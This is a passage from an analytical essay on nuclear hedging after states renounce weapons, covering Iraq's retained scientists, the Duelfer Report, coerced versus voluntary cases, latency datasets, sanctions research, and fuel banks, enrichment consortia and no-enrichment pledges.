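The Duelfer Report found that Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991, that Iraq made no concerted effort to restart it, and that its ability to do so declined year by year. To enrich uranium for a bomb, Iraq would have had to redevelop and test centrifuge manufacturing, build thousands of centrifuges, learn to run them together and produce tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. It had not rebuilt the plants to make the gas. When a Ugandan businessman offered to sell Iraq uranium in May 2001, the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi refused, saying that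 Iraq was under sanctions.

The scientists' skills faded as they worked on other things. The best example of an attempt to preserve them is a rail gun project that Khalid Ibrahim Sa'id, the former head of bomb design, began in 1999. He wanted the gun, which fires a projectile with an electric current, to shoot down coalition aircraft patrolling the no-fly zones. His staff could practise high-speed photography and flash X-rays, both useful in designing a bomb, and he said he hoped to train a new generation of physicists. But the gun's best shot fired a 28-gram piece of plastic at 885 metres per second, about the speed of a rifle bullet. Al-Sa'di thought the idea ridiculous and suspected that someone had invented it to get money.

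Saddam took more interest in the scientists even as their abilities declined. In December 1996 Iraq began selling oil under a UN programme meant to pay for food and medicine, and its finances recovered. From 1999 Saddam held regular meetings with the Atomic Energy Commission and increased its budget. By 2000 he was asking Huwaysh about the welfare of the former weapons scientists and calling them "my people". But money for salaries could not replace the enrichment plants Iraq had lost in 1991.

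Sanctions help explain both trends. Saddam wanted to end them more than he wanted a bomb, and if inspectors had found nuclear work, the Security Council would have had a reason to keep the sanctions. He could therefore pay scientists but not let them do the work that would have kept them expert. Iraq had no lawful enrichment plant where its engineers could stay in practice, as engineers in Japan and Brazil do.

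Narang's label "hider" fits Iraq before 1991. Afterwards Saddam told officials to keep the nuclear scientists employed and in the country, and his former nuclear chief, Jafar Diya Jafar, understood this as preparation for resuming weapons work. This was more deliberate than anything known about South Korea after 1976. But a hedging state must also be able to build weapons fairly quickly, and American intelligence agencies estimated in 1997 that Iraq would need five to seven years to make the material for one bomb, even with some foreign help. Saddam probably intended to hedge but had little of the capability that Japan has had, though there is no clear evidence that Japan intended to hedge.

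### How investigators inferred what Saddam wanted

According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, the key findings of the Duelfer Report on Saddam's aims, he wanted to recreate Iraq's banned weapons once sanctions ended, mainly because he feared Iran. He meant to concentrate on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons and to develop a nuclear capability gradually. The investigators found no written plan for this and no group of officials working on one. They relied on what his subordinates remembered of his occasional remarks, as the Iraq Survey Group recorded them:

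| Witness | Testimony | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Abd Hamid Mahmud, presidential secretary | Saddam told him privately that Iraq would reacquire such weapons after sanctions | He thought it possible if UN monitoring had ended too |
| Tariq Aziz, deputy prime minister | Saddam would have restarted the programmes, beginning with the nuclear one | Saddam never formally stated this |
| Jafar, former head of the nuclear programme | He thought Saddam would restart everything after sanctions | He never heard Saddam say so explicitly |
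| Huwaysh, head of the Military Industrial Commission | Saddam told officials that Iraq did not intend to return to its old programmes | Only if the Security Council kept its own promises, including a Middle East free of such weapons |
| Saddam, in custody | He implied that Iraq would have done what was necessary | He gave no plan |

All of these men were prisoners or were being questioned after a defeat, and many detainees feared prosecution. The investigators noticed that some blamed people who could not contradict them. Still, several had worked with Saddam for decades, and their testimony fits his orders to keep the scientists. The Iraq Survey Group called the evidence that he had a strategy of preserving capability "fragmentary and circumstantial", but in the next sentence it claimed "clear evidence" that he intended to resume weapons work as soon as sanctions ended. The testimony suggests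 that he probably did intend to resume, but it is much less clear when he would have acted or which weapon he would have pursued.

On 7 October 2004 President Bush said the Duelfer report proved that Saddam still knew how to make weapons of mass destruction, had what he needed to make them and intended to do so. Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* objected that the findings were more nuanced, since Saddam seemed to want some weapons he could not make and showed no sign of wanting others that he could. Iraq had some of the knowledge needed for nuclear weapons and Saddam probably intended to build them, but the country had no means of producing bomb material.

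### The monitoring planned for after sanctions

UN inspectors objected that the key findings discuss what Saddam would have done "after sanctions were removed" as if he would then have been free to act. Security Council resolutions provided for inspectors with unusual powers to stay in Iraq indefinitely after disarmament, and for controls on imports with both civil and military uses. The Council was not to lift trade sanctions until this monitoring was in place, and then only for civilian goods. Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. officials say report ignored plans to monitor Iraqi weapons* quotes Demetrius Perricos, the chief UN weapons inspector: "You couldn't have disarmament and stop monitoring afterward."

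The full report describes the monitoring resolutions, but its 19 pages of key findings leave them out, and politicians mostly quoted the key findings. The omission matters because Mahmud, one of the main witnesses, had made his forecast conditional on there being no monitoring. David Kay, who led the search before Duelfer, told Arms Control Today that monitors would have detected a restart of the nuclear programme, though they might have missed small-scale cheating on chemical and biological weapons.

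The plan would still have needed Iraq's cooperation. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out until November 2002, when it faced an invasion. During the strikes Saddam signed a secret resolution rejecting every Security Council decision since the Gulf War, although his aides knew of nothing he did to carry it out. Duelfer also told the Senate that sanctions had been in "free fall" before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments that had tired of sanctions might also have tired of monitoring.

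Perricos's objection therefore makes a successful restart look much less likely, though it does not change the conclusion about what Saddam probably wanted. Centrifuge plants take years to build, and monitors would have had those years to find one.

### How retained expertise came to look like a programme

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade. Their main evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges. They also cited as evidence Iraq's efforts "to re-establish and enhance its cadre of weapons personnel".

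The observation about personnel was largely correct. Saddam was giving nuclear scientists more money and attention, and had ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to keep them together. But it was a mistake to treat this as evidence of a weapons programme, because a government would do the same things to preserve the option of starting one later, or to get more out of its few good physicists.

The tubes influenced the estimate more than the personnel did, but they were not its only basis. The Department of Energy, which knew most about centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for something else but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It must have relied on other evidence, possibly including the scientists. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau distinguished latent capability from a programme. It saw "at least a limited effort to maintain and acquire nuclear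 weapons-related capabilities" but no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive approach to getting weapons.

Past surprises had made the other agencies more inclined to see a programme. In November 1990 they expected no Iraqi bomb until the late 1990s, and then discovered how much they had missed. In their 1997 assessment, they said they could not tell whether the five to seven years Iraq would need had already begun. *Case Study*, the chapter on Iraq by a commission the president appointed after the war, found that a reasonable hypothesis about Iraq "hardened into a presumption". Analysts came to require proof that Iraq had no programme and took contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. The tubes matched the size and material of rocket tubes Iraq had declared in 1996, but analysts dismissed the rockets as a cover story.

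Iraq's habit of hiding things made the mistake easier, because outsiders could see that it was hiding something and assumed it was weapons. Officials concealed an earlier rail gun project from inspectors even though its performance was well within the permitted limits. Guards also cleared sites of papers about Saddam's family, human rights abuses and war plans before inspections.

Even Huwaysh, the minister in charge of weapons factories, suspected a restart of the nuclear weapons programme. In 2001 two of the programme's veterans, Sa'id and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked him to help buy precise machine tools for a project they would not explain. Together with the pay rises and Saddam's new interest, the request made him wonder whether Saddam had grown tired of waiting for sanctions to end. The scientists who chose the machines later described them as cheap Taiwanese models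 that tended to break, and Iraq had declared them to the UN. Since even Huwaysh could misread these signs, foreign analysts had little chance of reading them correctly from a distance.

Investigators disagree about why the estimate was so confident. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, reports that a Senate committee found the estimate's main judgements either overstated or unsupported by the intelligence. The presidential commission blamed poor collection and analysis and found no evidence of political pressure. But Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* notes that the agencies had a generally accurate picture of the nuclear programme before 2002, and suggests that policymakers' views then began to influence them unduly. Carnegie's view has some support, because the evidence about Iraq's scientists had not changed enough in 2002 to explain the new confidence. The order for the tubes,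 however, was fairly recent.

Inspectors on the ground came closer to the truth. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the IAEA returned in November 2002 and judged that the tubes and magnets Iraq had sought were unlikely to be usable in a centrifuge programme. Its inspectors could check for the machines, gas and buildings that enrichment requires as well as scientists. They were still working when the United States and its allies prepared to invade in March 2003.

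## Did coerced states hedge more than states that gave up weapons voluntarily?

These twelve states give little reason to think that coerced states hedged more, though they are too few to settle the question. South Korea, Taiwan and Iraq each hid nuclear work or equipment after giving in to outside pressure. But Switzerland, which no stronger state had threatened, kept a secret committee on nuclear weapons for 11 years after it ratified the NPT. Strong pressure also usually left a state with fewer plants.

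The table compares the five states examined so far with West Germany and Libya, which also came under pressure, and with five states that writers often cite as voluntary cases. "Giving way" here means stopping or renouncing weapons work for any reason.

| State | Outside pressure | Capability before the pressure | Enrichment or reprocessing plants kept | Secret work after giving way | Later demands for a bomb |
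|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Strong | Bomb designers, no plant | None | Small experiments until 2000 (state's role disputed) | Most people in polls |
| Taiwan | Strong, twice | Reactor and small laboratory | None since 1988 | Separation plant begun after 1977; nothing known since 1988 | Little since 1988 |
| Iraq | Extreme: war and disarmament | Enrichment plants | None | Hidden papers and parts; no weapons work found | Saddam, in private |
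| Libya | Strong (disputed) | Centrifuges, no working plant | None | None known | None of note |
| West Germany | Strong (disputed) | Research | Enrichment | None known | Rare |
| Japan | Weak (disputed) | Reprocessing plant ready to start | Enrichment; an unfinished reprocessing plant | None known | A few politicians |
| Brazil | Moderate, from suppliers | Little | Enrichment | None known since 1990 | A few officials and a petition |
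| Ukraine | Strong, with rewards (disputed) | Inherited warheads, no plant | None | None known | Some politicians since 2014 |
| South Africa | Sanctions (effect disputed) | Enrichment and six bombs | None, but kept bomb material | None known | None of note |
| Argentina | Moderate, from suppliers | Laboratory reprocessing | Enrichment, idle for years | None known since 1991 | None of note |
| Sweden | Weak (disputed) | Reactors and laboratories | None | Research until 1972 (purpose disputed) | Rare |
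| Switzerland | Weak | Reactor and some plutonium | None | Study committee until 1988 | None of note |

Some of these entries would change under other reasonable rules. Brazil did its secret enrichment work after foreign suppliers had refused it technology but before it renounced weapons, so counting from the refusals would show secret work for both Brazil and Argentina. Miller would probably rate the pressure on Japan higher. The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014) quotes him saying that Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began moving towards an arsenal after China's 1964 test and that American efforts helped to stop them. The Japanese studies of those years show officials who wanted to keep the option of an arsenal, but not a government moving towards one.

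### The states added for comparison

West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory. It signed the NPT in 1969 after American pressure, which Gerzhoy considers decisive but his critics do not. It ran a pilot reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe from 1971 to 1990 and opened an enrichment plant at Gronau in 1985. The Gronau plant still operates, although Germany shut its last power reactors in 2023.

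Libya joined the NPT in 1975 and later bought centrifuges and a bomb design from A. Q. Khan's network. In December 2003, after years of sanctions and nine months after the invasion of Iraq, it renounced its nuclear weapons programme, and American aircraft flew out the key equipment within weeks. Analysts still disagree over whether Libya feared an attack or accepted a good offer.

Sweden worked on a bomb from the late 1940s and built heavy-water reactors that could have supplied the plutonium. It put off deciding whether to build a bomb for years, then signed the NPT in 1968. The United States had offered it cheap reactor fuel for peaceful use only, so American influence played some part in its choice.

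Switzerland declared in 1958 that its army should have nuclear weapons, and in 1962 voters rejected a proposal to ban them. It ratified the NPT in 1977, but a secret committee went on studying the option of building weapons until 1988. Switzerland also held about 20 kg of separated plutonium (two and a half significant quantities), which it had sent to the United States by 2016.

South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. It closed its enrichment plants by 1995 but kept highly enriched uranium from the bombs under safeguards. It had reasons to give up the weapons because the war in Angola had ended and apartheid was ending, and scholars disagree about how much sanctions also contributed.

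Argentina secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, joined the NPT in 1995 and reopened the plant in 2015 after a long stoppage. WISE Uranium Project's *World Nuclear Fuel Facilities*, updated in January 2026, also lists a unit there that can convert 64 tonnes of uranium a year into the gas needed for enrichment.

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine joined the NPT in December 1994 and had sent all the warheads to Russia by 1996, in return for security assurances and reactor fuel. The United States and Russia both pressed Ukraine hard to disarm, and it would have risked isolation by refusing, although many accounts call the decision voluntary.

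### Did strong pressure remove the plants?

Most of the states under the heaviest pressure kept no equipment, though they should have kept the most if coercion mainly led states to hedge. South Korea lost its French reprocessing contract, Taiwan's separation plant was filled with concrete, and Libya and Iraq lost nearly everything. Japan and Brazil, which faced milder pressure, still have enrichment plants.

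Four of the seven pressured states ended with no plant, and all four were among the five under strong pressure. West Germany, the fifth, kept a plant. If pressure had no effect on which states kept plants, chance would still produce that split one time in seven. If Gerzhoy's critics are right that West Germany belongs with the weaker cases, the probability falls to one in 35. But adding the other five states weakens the pattern. With Ukraine counted as strongly pressured, five of the six strongly pressured states have no plant, compared with three of the other six, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 27 per cent of the time. These calculations treat the states as a random draw, which they are not, but they show how much the result depends on how a single state is coded.

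The stronger state's demands explain the exception better than how hard it pushed. Washington wanted West Germany to give up nuclear weapons but did not insist that it forgo enrichment. In 1977 it demanded that Taiwan give up both, and in South Korea it specifically sought to stop a reprocessing plant. The earlier payoff example would predict this pattern.

The state of a country's plants may also have affected how much pressure it faced. Japan's reprocessing plant was ready to start when Carter objected, and Brazil's engineers had built their own centrifuges, so outsiders had little left to withhold. South Korea and Taiwan were still trying to buy equipment in Europe. If a patron presses hardest where it expects to succeed, its pressure will appear to have removed plants that a young, import-dependent programme might never have finished anyway. Force also removed home-built plants in Iraq,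 but only after a war.

States that gave up weapons voluntarily did not generally keep more plants either. Sweden, Switzerland and South Africa have none, although South Africa had built nuclear weapons. Sweden and South Africa no longer wanted weapons and had no strong commercial reason to keep the equipment, so they closed it without being forced to. States with growing nuclear industries that faced moderate or weak pressure kept the most equipment.

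Even an enrichment plant that survived may not be a weapons hedge. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity and that an American ban on Russian enriched uranium begins in 2028. Some countries are considering enriching their own uranium to protect against a supply shock. The Gronau plant sells its services abroad and has no German reactors left to supply, which suggests a commercial motive. However, Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) names Argentina, Germany and Taiwan among the countries that have used their bomb-making potential to deter threats or gain influence. If he is right, some pressured states and some less pressured ones have found latent capability useful.

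### Secret work and political demand

Covert work looks only slightly more common among the coerced states. Of the six states under strong pressure, South Korea, Taiwan and Iraq hid nuclear work after giving in. Among the other six, Switzerland and perhaps Sweden did. The hidden work varied greatly in seriousness. The Swiss held meetings, Iraqi scientists buried blueprints, South Korean scientists separated milligrams of nuclear material, and Taiwan was building a plant that could have supplied the material for a bomb.

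The Swiss committee nonetheless fits the definition of hedging better than the South Korean experiments do. It was an official body whose job concerned weapons, whereas South Korea said its scientists had acted without the government's knowledge. Switzerland had little capability to match its intention, and it did nothing that put the treaty at risk. But it is a clear example of a government that renounced the bomb voluntarily and still wanted to know how to get one.

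Political demand for nuclear weapons, by contrast, is strongest in South Korea and has revived in Ukraine, where some members of parliament called for a return to nuclear weapons after Russia's attack in 2014. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said he had told Donald Trump that Ukraine would need either nuclear weapons or NATO membership, but he then said Ukraine was not pursuing a bomb. Both countries gave way under pressure, but both also face a nuclear-armed enemy. The same is true of Taiwan, which has had little public demand for a bomb since 1988, so neither past coercion nor present danger is enough to create that demand.

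The idea that coercion left behind trained people and grievances more than facilities fits South Korea well and the others only in part. South Korea ended the 1970s with trained staff, no plant and a lasting complaint that Japan had got better terms. Iraq also kept trained people, but their skills faded. Taiwan kept and used its staff after 1977, but they gradually dispersed after 1988, and no comparable grievance has shaped its politics. Libya had bought most of its technology abroad and had fewer experts to begin with.

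### What the latency datasets count

Larger studies aren't limited to twelve cases, but they answer somewhat different questions. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) searched public records on the 69 countries that had built a research reactor for every enrichment or reprocessing plant on which work began between 1939 and 2012. They required two independent sources before including a plant, and at least five before concluding that a country had never pursued one. They found 241 plants in 31 countries, ten of which went on to build nuclear weapons. A later version of the data, *nl_1.2_df*, has 253 entries.

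Fuhrmann and Tkach recorded each plant's size, dates, safeguards and foreign help, and whether it began in secret or served a military purpose. Of the 31 countries, 22 had at least one plant with a military purpose and 21 had built at least one covertly. But their coding does not identify hedging, because they class a plant as civil if no weapons programme was under way, even if the country may have built it to keep the weapons option open. They mention Japan as a possible example. They also did not record whether anyone forced a country to close a plant.

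Their broadest measure counts a country as latent if it has a single working plant, even a laboratory, but Fuhrmann has since split the category. Lodgaard, reviewing Fuhrmann's 2024 book, reports that 13 countries reached partial latency, meaning they could make grams of fissile material in a laboratory. Ten more could make enough for at least one bomb but didn't build one, and another ten acquired nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann gave the same total of 33 in a talk at UCLA. The split matters for coerced states because South Korea's experiments would give it partial latency at most.

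Whitlark and Mehta counted 32 latent states, ten of which acquired weapons at some point. They found that 17 of the other 22 had once had a weapons programme and that only five, Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain, had pursued energy alone. This could be because states commonly keep their plants after stopping a weapons programme. But the count includes every state that had the capability at any time, so the result would be the same if states had built the plants for the programme and closed them when it ended.

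Whitlark and Mehta also cite a working paper, written with Molly Berkemeier and Paige Price Cone, that found no clear effect of sanctions, military force or diplomacy on latency itself. They call the result preliminary. It is closer to the question than most of the research, but it is at odds with the removal of the plants in Taiwan and South Korea, where American pressure clearly worked, though an average across many countries can hide such cases.

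If latency protects a state, any government, coerced or not, has a reason to keep it. Fuhrmann and Tkach compared pairs of states year by year from 1945 to 2000 and found that a latent state was nearly 40 per cent less likely to be the target of a military dispute than an otherwise average state without latency, though they warn that this is a correlation. Whitlark and Mehta think that others have overstated the protection. *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann 2024) uses methods better suited to finding causes, and examines how becoming latent changes a state's disputes, crises, foreign policy and the number of American troops it hosts.

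### Sanctions, rewards and the decision to stop

Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) covers countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, with a separate dataset of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions had rarely stopped existing weapons programmes but had deterred dependent states from starting them. According to Matthew Fuhrmann's review in Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), Miller's later book finds that sanctions stopped three of 22 ongoing programmes, or about 14 per cent.

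The low figure is misleading because it leaves out states that expected sanctions to hurt and so never started a programme. Fuhrmann compares this to judging speeding fines only by the drivers who received them. The fines would seem to fail, because the drivers they deter never appear in the records. States that expected sanctions and started anyway were already willing to bear them. But South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before Congress passed its laws, so they had not expected the punishment, and they gave way when it came.

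The other reviewers accept that sanctions mattered but question how much of the change was due to them. Julia Macdonald points out that the main exporters of nuclear technology tightened their rules in the same years, which makes the effects hard to separate. Fuhrmann suspects that Miller's comparison of the periods before and after 1976 may partly reflect the effect of the NPT, although the result holds when Miller accounts for membership. Andrew Coe disputes Miller's claim that rewards work less well than sanctions. He argues that France and Pakistan expected American favours whether or not they stopped, so the offers gave them no reason to stop.

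Miller measures whether states started or ended a weapons programme. A state that gave up the idea of a bomb and built a lawful enrichment plant instead would count as a success for sanctions, even if its government chose the plant as a hedge. His results are therefore compatible with either widespread hedging or none among the states that the United States deterred.

Mehta reached a different view of sanctions in her doctoral dissertation, *Deproliferation Dynamics*, which used data on nuclear weapons activity from 1945 to 2007. Nearly three times as many states had stopped such activity as had continued it. States offered political and military rewards were more likely to stop, while economic sanctions and military force may have made stopping less likely. The sanctions result is hard to interpret because, she suggested, outsiders tend to threaten the states that value a weapon most, and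 those states are the least likely to give in.

In her later book, *Delaying Doomsday*, she gives punishment a larger role and argues that rewards and sanctions work best together, with the threat of force in the background. According to the chapter summaries in ScienceGate's *nuclear reversal*, she tested six hypotheses on every state that had engaged in nuclear weapons activity, following each state over time. Reviewing the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Vivek Thangam finds the evidence strong but objects that she records sanctions only as present or absent, so a travel ban on a few officials counts the same as cutting a whole industry off from world trade. Thangam also wanted her to test whether threats of force push some states towards nuclear weapons in the first place.

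Mattiacci and Jones (2016) report the finding closest to a theory of hedging in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*. They modelled nuclear programmes as reversible, so a state could start one, stop it or acquire a weapon. Latent capability made a state more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons, but it also made a state with a programme more likely to stop. They argue that a state that can easily restart its programme gives up less by ending it.

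A hedger would reason this way, although the model cannot show that any government did. The same pattern could appear if visible plants attracted more outside pressure, or if countries advanced enough to build them also had more trade to lose. Mattiacci and Jones also found that the non-proliferation system discourages states from starting a programme but makes those that already have one less likely to give it up. If their explanation holds for coerced states, it suggests that letting a state keep some latent capability makes it easier to get that state to end its programme.

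None of these studies measures coerced adherence directly. Miller and Mehta record pressure and what happened to weapons programmes, while the latency datasets record plants. To test whether coercion leads to hedging, researchers would have to combine the two kinds of data by coding why each state stopped and then tracking its plants, staff and secret work for decades afterwards. Even then, they would have trouble recording intent.

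### Why coerced states are hard to compare with the rest

Stronger states mostly pressure governments that want a weapon, and those governments would be the most likely to hedge if left alone. Comparing hedging rates between pressured and unpressured states can therefore mislead. Suppose that 30 governments are keen on a bomb and 60 are lukewarm, that half of the keen ones and a tenth of the lukewarm ones hedge, and that pressure changes nobody's behaviour. If a great power pressures 20 keen governments and ten lukewarm ones, 11 of those 30 will hedge, or 37 per cent. Among the 60 it leaves alone, ten will hedge, or 17 per cent. Pressure would seem to have doubled the rate of hedging even though it had no effect.

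If patrons prefer to coerce allies that depend on them for fuel and troops, selection can also hide hedging that coercion causes, because those allies cannot easily keep an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Coercion will then look better at ending latency than it would be against a more independent country. South Korea and Taiwan badly wanted protection and depended on the United States for it, so both biases apply to them. The biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

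Some of the most informative cases are missing. Governments that expected sanctions and never began a programme may have left few records. Many proliferation datasets also omit West Germany, as Miller noted in his review of Gerzhoy. West Germany is the one state in the table that kept enrichment despite what may have been strong pressure, so leaving it out makes coercion look more effective at removing plants.

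Investigators have also looked harder at the coerced states, using an informant in Taiwan, the Additional Protocol in South Korea and captured files in Iraq. No outside power searched Switzerland in the same way, and its committee became public only after it had closed. Fuhrmann and Tkach accept that their data may miss plants that are still secret. Outsiders might find no trace of a successful hedge, so the slightly higher rate of secret work among coerced states may partly reflect closer scrutiny.

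Comparing a state with itself avoids some of these problems. Taiwan faced the same enemy and the same patron at both halts, and it is known to have resumed secret work only after the halt that left it with a reactor. Its leaders also changed between the halts, but this comparison is still better evidence about the lasting effects of coercion than one between Taiwan and Sweden.

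## Fuel banks, shared enrichment plants and promises not to enrich

A state can usually justify an enrichment plant on energy security grounds, so a plant alone is weak evidence of hedging. Governments have tried to remove that justification by stockpiling fuel for countries whose suppliers fail them, selling countries shares in enrichment plants abroad, and offering reactor technology to countries that promise never to enrich. If a state has a secure fuel supply and still insists on its own plant, outsiders have more reason to suspect it of hedging.

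A fuel guarantee makes a state's continued wish for its own enrichment plant stronger evidence of hedging, but how much stronger depends on why states want plants. Suppose ten states want one, eight for civil reasons and two to keep a weapons option. With no other information, the chance that any one of them is hedging is 20 per cent. If a guarantee satisfies six of the eight civil states, four states still want a plant and half of them are hedging. But if only two of the eight were worried about supply, and the others wanted exports, jobs or prestige, eight states still want a plant and the chance rises only to 25 per cent. Brazil would probably still want a plant, since the one it has at Resende owes more to pride than to fuel shortages.

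### The reserves in Kazakhstan and Siberia

In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) proposed an international bank of low-enriched uranium. According to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank*, the aim was to keep countries interested in nuclear power from feeling they had to enrich uranium themselves. NTI offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if IAEA member states found another $100 million and the Agency approved the plan. Some developing countries feared that richer ones would use the bank as an excuse to deny them the technology. The IAEA's Board approved the bank in 2010.

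The IAEA's fuel bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The IAEA owns the uranium and treats it as a last resort, for when exceptional circumstances cut off a power station's fuel and the state cannot buy any elsewhere. Donors pledged $150 million, which the IAEA expected to cover set-up and running costs until 2036. To draw on the bank, a state must be complying with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, and must pay the full cost of replacing what it takes.

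Russia keeps a second reserve, of 120 tonnes, at Angarsk in Siberia under a 2010 agreement with the IAEA. It pays for the storage, and a state that has lost its supply for political reasons can ask the Agency to have fuel released at the market price. The conditions are similar to those in Kazakhstan. But Russia is also the world's largest supplier of enrichment, so the Angarsk reserve is least reassuring to a country that fears being cut off by Russia.

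The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* cites the Kazakh plant's operator as saying that nobody had requested fuel since the bank opened in December 2019. No state is known to have drawn on the Angarsk reserve either. The reserves may still have helped deter cutoffs, because a supplier gains less from cutting off a customer who can get fuel elsewhere. The lack of requests may also mean that the ordinary market already supplied nearly everyone, in which case the reserves removed a fear that few governments had.

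### Why guaranteed fuel does not satisfy every state

The Kazakh bank is small. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank* reports that its 90 tonnes of uranium is enough to run one 1,000-megawatt reactor. Saudi Arabia alone plans two reactors of 1,400 megawatts each. The bank supplies uranium, not finished fuel, so a state would still need a company to make fuel assemblies for its particular reactor. The government that cut off the state's uranium supply might be able to stop that company too.

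The bank's conditions exclude some of the states with the strongest reasons to fear a cut-off. A government that other countries accuse of breaking its safeguards agreement may lose its commercial suppliers and its access to the bank over the same dispute. Relaxing the conditions would help that government, but the bank might then be supplying uranium to a weapons programme.

NTI argued at the launch that the bank would save countries the significant cost of building their own plants. That saving would appeal to a utility. It matters less to a ministry that wants an enrichment industry, and not at all to officials who want a weapons option, because the bank would supply fuel but no technology. Neither reserve requires its customers to renounce enrichment, so a hedging state can accept the guarantee and still build its own plant.

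### What the partners in Urenco and Eurodif share

Shared ownership offers a state more than a guarantee does, since it would own part of its supplier. The two main European examples divide ownership and technology very differently:

| | Urenco | Eurodif |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, by a treaty of 1970 | France with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden, in 1973 |
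| Ownership | The British and Dutch governments hold a third each, German utilities the rest | France held the majority and its partners smaller stakes |
| Technology | The three countries developed and shared centrifuge designs | France kept control of its own method, gaseous diffusion |
| Plants | One in each of the three countries, and one in the United States | One, at Tricastin in France, which closed in 2012 |
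| Product | Sold to utilities, under export rules the three governments agree | Partners could take enriched uranium in proportion to their stakes |

Urenco's three governments can block one another's exports of technology. The Netherlands, for example, stopped West Germany from supplying centrifuges to Brazil. But each country has an enrichment plant on its own territory, so Germany gained latent capability by joining. To use the Gronau plant for weapons, it would have to break its treaty with Britain and the Netherlands.

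Eurodif's partners had a right to fuel but no access to the enrichment machines. This was better for non-proliferation, but it could leave a partner without fuel if it fell out with France. Iran acquired an indirect stake of about 10 per cent in 1975, after Sweden left, and the Shah lent $1 billion for the project. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled its order and stopped payments. When it later wanted its share of the uranium, France refused to deliver. The two countries argued over the loan until 1991. Iran kept its stake but never received any enriched uranium, and its officials still cite the affair as a reason to enrich at home. They seldom mention that Iran cancelled first, but they are right that a foreign shareholder depends on the country that hosts the plant.

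Urenco failed to keep its centrifuge designs secret. A. Q. Khan worked from 1972 to 1975 for a subcontractor of its Dutch partner, where he translated German documents about centrifuges. He took designs and lists of suppliers back to Pakistan, which used them to produce material for its first bombs. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Iran's first centrifuges at Natanz were based on one of the stolen designs.

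No comparable theft from Eurodif is known. French secrecy may be part of the reason, but a diffusion plant is also enormous and uses a lot of electricity, so a thief's government would have found it much harder to copy. It is still safer for one experienced country to run the machines while the others share only the fuel, but governments that want the technology are unlikely to be satisfied with that.

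### The consortium proposals for Iran

In the spring of 2025, during talks that Oman mediated, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for Iran and its Arab neighbours. They disagreed about where to put the plant, and Iran insisted on continuing to enrich on its own soil. According to press accounts, the American offer would have let Iran enrich at a low level only until the consortium was supplying fuel from outside the country. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, before the negotiators had settled the matter, and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites nine days later.

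The idea of a regional consortium returned in February 2026, before war began on the 28th. i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment* relays a *New York Times* report, based on four unnamed Iranian officials, that Iran would suspend most nuclear work for three to five years and then join a consortium. It would enrich only to 1.5 per cent, for medical research, and dilute its 400 kg of highly enriched uranium in stages. American negotiators reportedly wanted Iran to dismantle its three main sites, hand over the uranium and accept permanent limits.

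Since then, the two governments have mostly bargained over more urgent matters. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that a memorandum in June called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver. By September Iran was offering to send its most highly enriched stock to a third party, but wanted to postpone broader nuclear talks until after a deal on the Strait of Hormuz, according to The National's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026). In November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). That month Iran also sent Washington a nuclear proposal through Qatar, but would discuss it only after the United States had met seven demands (The Jerusalem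 Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*). No consortium had emerged by early December.

The argument over the site was about breakout time. If the plant were abroad and Iran dismantled its own, Iran would have to rebuild before it could make bomb material. If the plant were in Iran, foreign staff would probably notice any attempt to rearrange the centrifuges, but Iran could expel them and keep the machines. The Arab partners would then own a share of a plant that supplied them with no enriched uranium, as Iran did at Tricastin.

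### The Emirati and Taiwanese promises

The third remedy is a legal promise. The Arms Control Association (2026) defines the "gold standard" as a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that requires a country to give up enrichment and reprocessing permanently. Members of Congress often use the term to include the Additional Protocol.

The United Arab Emirates accepted these terms in 2009, agreeing not to have an enrichment or reprocessing plant on its territory or do any related work there. It had already announced this policy in 2008 to persuade other governments that its nuclear plans were peaceful. In exchange for accepting the terms, it gained access to American nuclear technology, and a South Korean consortium built it four large reactors that use some of that technology. It also obtained a clause that lets it seek new terms if the United States gives another state in the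 region a better deal.

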